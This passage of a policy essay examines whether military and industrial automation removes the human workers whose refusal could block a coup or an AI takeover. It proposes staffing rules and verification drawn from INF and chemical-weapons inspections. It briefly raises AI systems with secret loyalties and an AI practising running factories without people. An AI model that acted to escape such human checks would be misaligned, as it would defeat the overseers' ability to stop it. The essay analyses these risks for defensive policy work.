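So far the evidence mostly supports Lindsay. In an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026), he points out that the best-known recent systems advise people, who make the decisions. These systems include Israel's Lavender and Gospel, used in Gaza, and the US military's Maven, which identifies possible targets in Iran with help from Anthropic's Claude. Lindsay argues that Israel's loose rules of engagement probably contributed more to excessive civilian deaths in Gaza than soldiers' tendency to trust the software.

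US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds, which raises doubts about how much people were really deciding. Still, the US military could easily have supplied the roughly 42 officers, working around the clock, needed to give each target an hour of one officer's attention, and planners had probably chosen many targets beforehand. Officers are supposed to review every target, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* warns that they may rely too much on the system. Officers who approve whatever the system shows them are unlikely to refuse an illegal order.

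Large organisations have also been slow to change. The US military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to put commercial language models across its classified and unclassified networks. But eight months later, *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) reported little sign that AI was automating the work of the Pentagon's staff officers. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as the example.

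The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a more direct test, because its purpose is to speed up the use of drones and robots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, together with new military specialties. He said the armed forces needed "institutional knowledge and career paths" for people who fight with autonomous systems (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Automation is adding headquarters, careers and committees, much as Lindsay predicted.

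The plan would also worry Forethought because it brings the military's scattered drone efforts together under one four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The new command needs legislation, and under a memo of 30 November its planners are to consult Congress by the end of the year. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Armies often put related work under one officer for efficiency, and most of the command's stated mission is to build and adapt drones quickly, so this consolidation is not evidence of a plot. Whether it makes a plot easier will depend on how many people have to pass on an order before the machines act on it.

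None of these systems can replace a soldier who is told to fire on a crowd, so Lindsay's success so far is weak evidence about armies with machines that can. Davidson notes that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, which makes it very hard for a president to use them in a coup. He thinks current law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions. If such robots replaced soldiers, the country could lose that protection without anyone breaking a law.

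### The lives that automation saves

Armies still have good reasons to automate. Ukraine's ground robots completed roughly 200,000 missions in the first 11 months of 2026. If even one in 100 of those missions would have killed a person had a person done it, the robots saved about 2,000 lives. Automation also protects the workers who handle explosives. Ukraine's elected government is defending itself against a much larger neighbour, which is probably a greater threat to its democracy than its own army is. A democracy that refused to automate for fear of a coup might lose a war to a dictatorship that did automate.

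The prospect of casualties discourages governments from starting wars, so saving soldiers' lives weakens this deterrent. Lindsay observes that if AI reduces what both sides lose by fighting, they have less to gain from a peaceful deal. He doubts that AI will reduce these losses in practice, since drones in Ukraine have contributed to a war of attrition. He also cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to attack civilians instead.

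Automating some military jobs endangers democracy much more than automating others. An unarmed robot that carries food to a trench replaces a driver who might have refused to go, but it can't arrest members of parliament. A robot that can patrol a city replaces soldiers in the job where their refusal matters most, and it saves fewer lives, because policing a capital is usually much safer than driving to the front. An army could therefore get most of the safety benefit by automating supply, mine clearance and casualty evacuation, while leaving people to do any work that involves force against the country's own citizens. General-purpose robots would make this division harder to maintain, since a machine that can load a truck and carry a stretcher could probably also learn to hold a rifle.

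## Rules that keep people necessary, and how to verify them

Reserving certain jobs for people would require a rule, because an army or company that is free to choose can replace its workers a few at a time. A job that the rule protects can serve as a governance lever, a point where a rule or a refusal can change what a supply chain or an AI system does. To check that the rule works, someone has to confirm that people are still necessary, which is much harder than confirming that they are present.

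### Five tests for a lever

A group's work is a good lever only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is the work necessary, so that output falls if it stops?
2. Would outsiders notice if the workers stopped or disappeared?
3. Are the workers hard to replace?
4. Are they free to refuse?
5. Is the cost of keeping them bearable?

A human role provides leverage only if the work is necessary, the worker can withhold it, and governments can verify that people still do it. The officer with the second missile key, for example, doesn't meet the first condition. A technician working under threat does necessary work but can't withhold it. If a fab quietly dismissed its technicians, governments would lose leverage without knowing it.

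Doing well on one test can mean doing badly on another. Grid operators pass the second test easily but do badly on the fifth, because a blackout hurts everyone. Workers who take years to train are hard to replace after a walkout, but they are just as hard to replace when they retire, which makes them expensive to rely on.

A law requiring human staff, like one requiring a human signature, no longer keeps people necessary once robots can do their work and someone is willing to break the law. To keep people physically necessary, a government would have to stop companies from building such robots or from designing machines the robots could service, which would be far more intrusive. A staffing law could still hinder a human plotter, because the staff would see him break it before his factory could run without them.

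### Five rules compared

**Staffed maintenance in fabs.** A law could reserve some repairs for people, though no government appears to have passed or proposed one. The dockworkers' contract, a private agreement, has a similar rule that requires an operator for each new stacking crane.

**Two-person steps in weapons production.** Nuclear forces have long required two people to be present when anyone handles a warhead. A government could extend the idea to factories that make armed robots, so that no robot leaves until two people have each done part of the work. This too is only a possibility. Duncan, the head of the US Army's munitions command, told Wheaton that there will always be "a human in the loop", but that is one commander's expectation, which his successor could drop.

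**Limits on robots that build or repair robots.** A government could require people to do a certain share of robot assembly and repair. Nobody seems to have worked out a detailed proposal. Losing human repairers would constrain an AI system sooner than losing human assemblers. If robots last five years but need a repair every month, the system could use its existing robots for years without human assemblers, but would be short of robots within weeks without human repairers.

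**Protection for workers who refuse or report.** US law already protects employees of defence contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and workers in many countries may refuse a job that puts their lives at immediate risk. A technician who refuses to repair a robot because she fears someone will use it illegally usually has much weaker protection.

**Conditions in military purchasing.** Armies already use contracts to specify how people and machines will work together, according to a note by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) on research by the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Forethought recommends that governments go further by buying military AI from several suppliers, letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and using purchasing terms to make AI developers check their systems for secret loyalties. These proposals concern only the AI, so a condition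 that people must do certain jobs in the factory would be an addition.

| Rule | Work necessary? | Absence noticed? | Hard to replace? | Free to refuse? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed maintenance in fabs | Yes, until robots can do it | Within weeks | Yes | Usually | Low now, higher as robots improve |
| Two-person steps in weapons production | Only if both do physical work | At once | Depends on the step | Less so in wartime | Slower output, more people at risk |
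| Limits on robots that build or repair robots | Yes, if robots never learn the work | Weeks for repair, years for assembly | Varies by job | Usually | Potentially very high |
| Protection for workers who refuse or report | No effect | More likely | Slightly, if employers can't dismiss them | Yes | Low |
| Conditions in military purchasing | Depends on the contract | When the army inspects or takes delivery | Depends on the contract | Only if the contract protects them | Higher prices, slower delivery |

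Protecting workers does not make them necessary, so it can't replace the other rules. But without that protection, the other rules might preserve jobs whose holders are too afraid to refuse anything. Purchasing conditions have the practical advantage that an army can enforce them without waiting for a new law, by withholding payment from a supplier that breaks them.

### What the UN talks cover

The most closely related international talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument on them. The parties put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, and the United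 States and Russia had opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The December 2025 version of the experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or otherwise acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states in August 2026 to keep the draft's prohibitions. But on 3 September the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing.

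The chair gave his reasons for the deletion in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The experts adopted their report the next day. The chair's later summary of the report for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* listed a definition of the weapons, the laws of war, human judgement and control, reducing risks, and accountability, but not production. He had said that the deleted paragraph might return in future negotiations, so the experts could take it up again in 2027.

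Even the deleted paragraph would have done little to keep factory workers necessary. It concerned only which weapons states make, so a factory with no people could still have made lawful ones. The talks are mainly about the people who command and use the weapons. Under the December draft, for example, states should ensure that autonomous weapons have a responsible chain of command and that someone can deactivate them in time.

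An ICRC proposal bears more directly on coups. The ICRC wants to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and warns that police might otherwise end up with them. A limit on use in war might not apply to robots that clear a city square in peacetime, but a ban on development would leave a coup plotter with fewer of these robots to misuse.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

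An inspector checking a factory may have to establish four separate things. Presence means people are at the site. Competence means they can do the work, and necessity means output would fall without them. Freedom to refuse means they could stop work without serious punishment. If a company paid 50 people to sit in a break room, that would establish only presence.

The owner's incentives are also different from those behind most claims about dark factories. Companies that want to impress investors exaggerate how little they depend on people. Under a rule that requires people, they would have reason to exaggerate how much. An inspector could gather evidence in this order:

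1. **Payroll and access records.** Payroll shows whom the company pays, and access records show whose badges entered the building. They are good evidence of presence if they agree with records kept for other purposes. Everyone who enters a fab's cleanroom wears a special suit, for example, so the number of suits sent for cleaning should roughly match the number of entries. Maintenance logs may show who was assigned to each job, but not whether that person did more than watch.
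2. **Site visits.** An unannounced visit can confirm presence, and watching a whole repair can show competence. The inspector should choose both the job and the worker, because the company would choose its best. She may also find things that the records leave out, such as a row of idle maintenance robots. But she can't see what would happen if the people were gone.
3. **Staff interviews.** A technician who can explain in detail how she traced a difficult fault is probably competent, since such an account is hard to rehearse. Interviews are also the main evidence about freedom to refuse. The inspector can ask what happened to the last person who turned down an order, or who holds the workers' passports. Frightened workers may lie, so she should also talk to people who have left the company.
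4. **Trial stand-downs.** In a stand-down, a group stops work for an agreed time while the machines keep running. This is the most direct test of necessity, but it is better at disproving necessity than at proving it. If output holds up for well over the plant's buffer time, the people were not needed during the trial. If output falls, the owner may have switched off robots that could have taken over. A trial shorter than the buffer time shows very little.

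A stand-down also lets an AI system practise running a factory alone, which AI Impacts warns against. Inspectors could reduce this danger by testing only a small part of one plant for a short time, and they should not test a whole supply chain at once.

### Thirteen years at the gates of two missile plants

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each then stationed inspectors at one of the other's plants. Neither country had ever agreed to 24-hour inspection of an arms plant before, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, on the Federation of American Scientists website.

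Soviet inspectors began work on 5 July 1988 at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. They watched every vehicle that left and walked along the two-mile fence at random times, FAS reports. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, but the inspectors did not have to search them all, because the United States had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to hold something the size of the first stage of its banned Pershing II missile. The inspectors then used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

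The American inspectors had a harder job at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The plant had made the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 was leaving inside a slightly larger SS-25, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. They needed an X-ray scanner big enough for a railway wagon, but the scanner was not ready until January 1990, 18 months after inspections began (FAS describes the installation). At Magna, by contrast, production of Pershing motors had ended a year before the Soviet inspectors arrived.

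The treaty shows that rival governments can accept long-term inspectors at a working factory, even a privately owned one, if each side gets the same rights. Inspections also need not be very expensive. Housing in Utah for 30 Soviet inspectors cost $1.6 million. If 100 fabs and robot factories each needed 30 inspectors, they would need 3,000 in total, a small number for such large industries.

Watching the gate worked for missiles because a missile stage can't be smaller than a certain size. It would also work for a limit on the number of robots a factory ships. But it would reveal little about whether a fab still needs its technicians, because the robot hand that replaced them could arrive in a van and its software over a network. Telling permitted items from forbidden ones would also be harder than it was at Votkinsk, because a permitted maintenance robot and a forbidden one might be the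 same machine with different software, which an X-ray wouldn't show.

Inspections at both plants ended on 31 May 2001, when the right to inspect expired, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*. The ban remained in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that the US State Department reported each year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile. Continuing the inspections might not have prevented this, since inspectors at one plant's gate can't see what another plant makes. Still, a staffing rule would need inspections for as long as it applied, because an owner could automate the work at any time.

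### What chemical weapons inspectors may do

The treaty that bans chemical weapons covers many more factories. Governments declare each year which sites work with certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations and deter cheating, according to guidance from DESNZ, the UK's energy department. Chipmakers could similarly declare how many people they need for each task, and inspectors could check a sample.

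The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out what inspectors may do. When they arrive, plant staff can brief them for up to three hours. The inspectors then have a right to "unimpeded access" to the site, within the terms of the treaty and any agreement for that plant. They choose what to inspect and may examine the records they consider relevant. These powers would also work well for checking staffing.

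Inspectors would need a new power to order a stand-down. They may not operate a plant themselves, though they can ask its representative to carry out particular operations. They must also avoid delaying production unnecessarily, and ordering a stand-down means deliberately risking a delay.

The rules on interviews would carry over badly. Inspectors may question any staff member, but only with representatives of the inspected government in the room. If the government objects that a question is irrelevant and the chief inspector insists, the government receives the question in writing and answers it. These rules may be good enough for a question about a storage tank, but a technician threatened by her government could hardly say so in front of its officials. The INF Treaty would not have helped her either, since Soviet inspectors in Utah always had American escorts when they went to local clubs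 and sports events, and could not visit private homes.

The host government has up to 12 hours after the inspectors reach the country to get them to the site. A plant would have trouble removing every trace of a chemical in that time, but it could easily bring in 50 people with staff badges. It couldn't teach them to repair an etching machine that quickly, so a surprise test of competence is much more useful than a headcount.

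### Signs that a chokepoint is going

The earliest signs that a fab is preparing to use robots will probably be in what it buys, and staff numbers may be among the last things to change. The fab would buy machines with panels, bolts and seals that a simple gripper can handle, and spare parts in packaging that the gripper can open. SEMI's proposed standards would make both more common.

Later signs would appear in how the fab organises its work. Software might respond to a predicted fault by ordering the part and booking a robot, with no human planner. Technicians might have to record each repair in enough detail for an AI system to learn from it. The time needed to train a newcomer might also fall sharply.

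Explosives makers may give more warning because they need approval to change a process. An application to let robots do a step would reveal the plan well before the robots started. In military transport, the sign to watch for is automatic loading and unloading.

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, packaging that a robot can open is also easier for a person in gloves to open. An inspector should be more suspicious when several signs appear at the same plant and the official number of technicians stays the same, since some of those technicians may no longer be necessary.

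### An inspector in a fab

Suppose a fab has 100 etching chambers that each need servicing once a month, and an inspector has to judge whether it still needs the 12 technicians who maintain them. These figures are invented.

She starts with the records. The 12 technicians each work 150 hours a month, or 1,800 hours in total, which matches the company's claim that each of the 100 monthly jobs takes 18 hours of their time. But the access logs show they spent only 600 hours in the etching area. The technicians are clearly at the fab, but machines may be doing two-thirds of the work the company credits to them.

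Next she picks three chambers that are due for service and watches the work. At two of them, a robot does all the physical work while a technician approves each stage on a screen. At the third, the technician has to fit a seal. The inspector also shows each technician the data from a chamber that recently failed its tests and asks what went wrong. Two give good explanations, but one has no idea, so the company may be counting people who can't do the hardest part of the job.

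She then arranges a stand-down in which technicians stay away from 20 of the chambers for ten days. Those chambers need 20 jobs a month, so about seven fall due in that time. Robots complete five. The other two jobs are seal replacements and have to wait.

If two jobs in seven need a person, the whole fab has about 29 such jobs a month. At 18 hours each, that is about 520 hours, or enough work for three or four people. This is close to the estimate from the access logs, which was 600 hours, or the work of four people. But seven jobs is a very small sample, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%, so she should extend the trial if the fab can tolerate the disruption. She should also ask the robot's maker whether the same model fits seals anywhere else, in case the company told its robots not to fit them.

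If nobody did the 29 jobs, more than a quarter of the chambers could be overdue within a month, and output would probably start to fall. Whether the technicians could cause a long stoppage depends on who could replace them. They would be a chokepoint if the equipment maker had no engineers to spare and training replacements took 18 months, but not much of one if the maker could send four qualified engineers within a week.

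Finally, she meets the technicians away from the plant. Two of the best seal fitters are foreigners whose visas depend on the company, and they say they would have to leave the country if they refused an order. They are present, competent and doing necessary work, but they are not really free to refuse.

She concludes that the fab still needs people, but about four instead of 12, and mainly to fit seals. A rule requiring 12 technicians wouldn't keep people necessary, because the company could still obey it after its robots had learned to fit seals. She would do better to recommend a rule that keeps that task for people, and visas that don't depend on the employer.

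### How the rules could fail

The people a rule protects may end up only signing off on a machine's work. A technician who approves a robot's work on a screen will tend to accept what the robot suggests. This is called automation bias, and the UN experts' December draft asked states to reduce it among people who use autonomous weapons. Inspectors could measure the problem by secretly including some jobs with known faults and counting how many the technicians reject. A rule could also require whoever approves a repair to do part of it.

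A company could also move the staff abroad. If the 12 technicians supervised the fab by video from another country, they might still be necessary, but the fab's government couldn't protect them or interview them in private. The government of the country they work from might be able to order them to stop or continue working. A rule could require key staff to live within reach of the plant, as the dockworkers' contract does for work that technology lets an employer move.

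Some rivals may not join. JURIST reports that campaigners counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, but two of the largest military powers helped block a treaty mandate. Governments that control exports of chipmaking machines could make inspections a condition of sale. This would pressure fabs that need the machines, but not a country that can make its own.

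A ruler could cancel a staffing law by decree in a day. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it thinks one person could not remove some of them, such as limits built into an AI system's terms of service and enforced by software. But if the staffing law had also kept the fab from buying robot-ready machines, the ruler would still need the technicians until he could replace the machines. The effects of a rule would therefore last longer if it changed how companies build factories and not only whom they employ.

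### The case against keeping people necessary

Wages would probably be the smallest cost. In an invented example, a fab with $10 billion in annual sales keeps 50 technicians at $100,000 each, which costs $5 million a year. If human maintenance cut the fab's output by 2%, it would lose $200 million in annual sales, 40 times as much. Manual work does cause errors and contamination, and the performance gap between people and machines will grow as the machines improve. The public would pay too, through more expensive chips for hospitals and phones as well as for weapons.

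Some workers would also get hurt. Shim lists exposure to hazardous materials among the risks of maintaining chipmaking equipment by hand. In an ammunition plant, a two-person step beside explosives endangers two people when a machine might do the work without endangering anyone. Moving one of them to a control room would be safer, but she might end up only signing off on the work. This is a strong reason not to use two-person steps for filling shells. They make more sense for safer jobs, such as installing the software that determines whose orders a military robot obeys.

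For a country at war, lost production could cause more deaths than factory accidents. Ukraine ordered 22,000 ground robots for 2026. If a rule had cut deliveries by 10%, Ukraine would have had 2,200 fewer robots, enough for about 20,000 missions at the year's average rate. Soldiers would have had to make those journeys themselves or leave others without food, ammunition or evacuation.

Reciprocal inspections could reduce the disadvantage, as they did for missiles, but they would not remove it, because a country that would struggle to hide a large fab could still easily hide a change in who does the work inside it. This objection is especially strong against limits on robots that build or repair robots, because those limits would sacrifice the most output and give the greatest advantage to a country that cheated. A government can protect workers who refuse or report at little cost and without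 waiting for its rivals.
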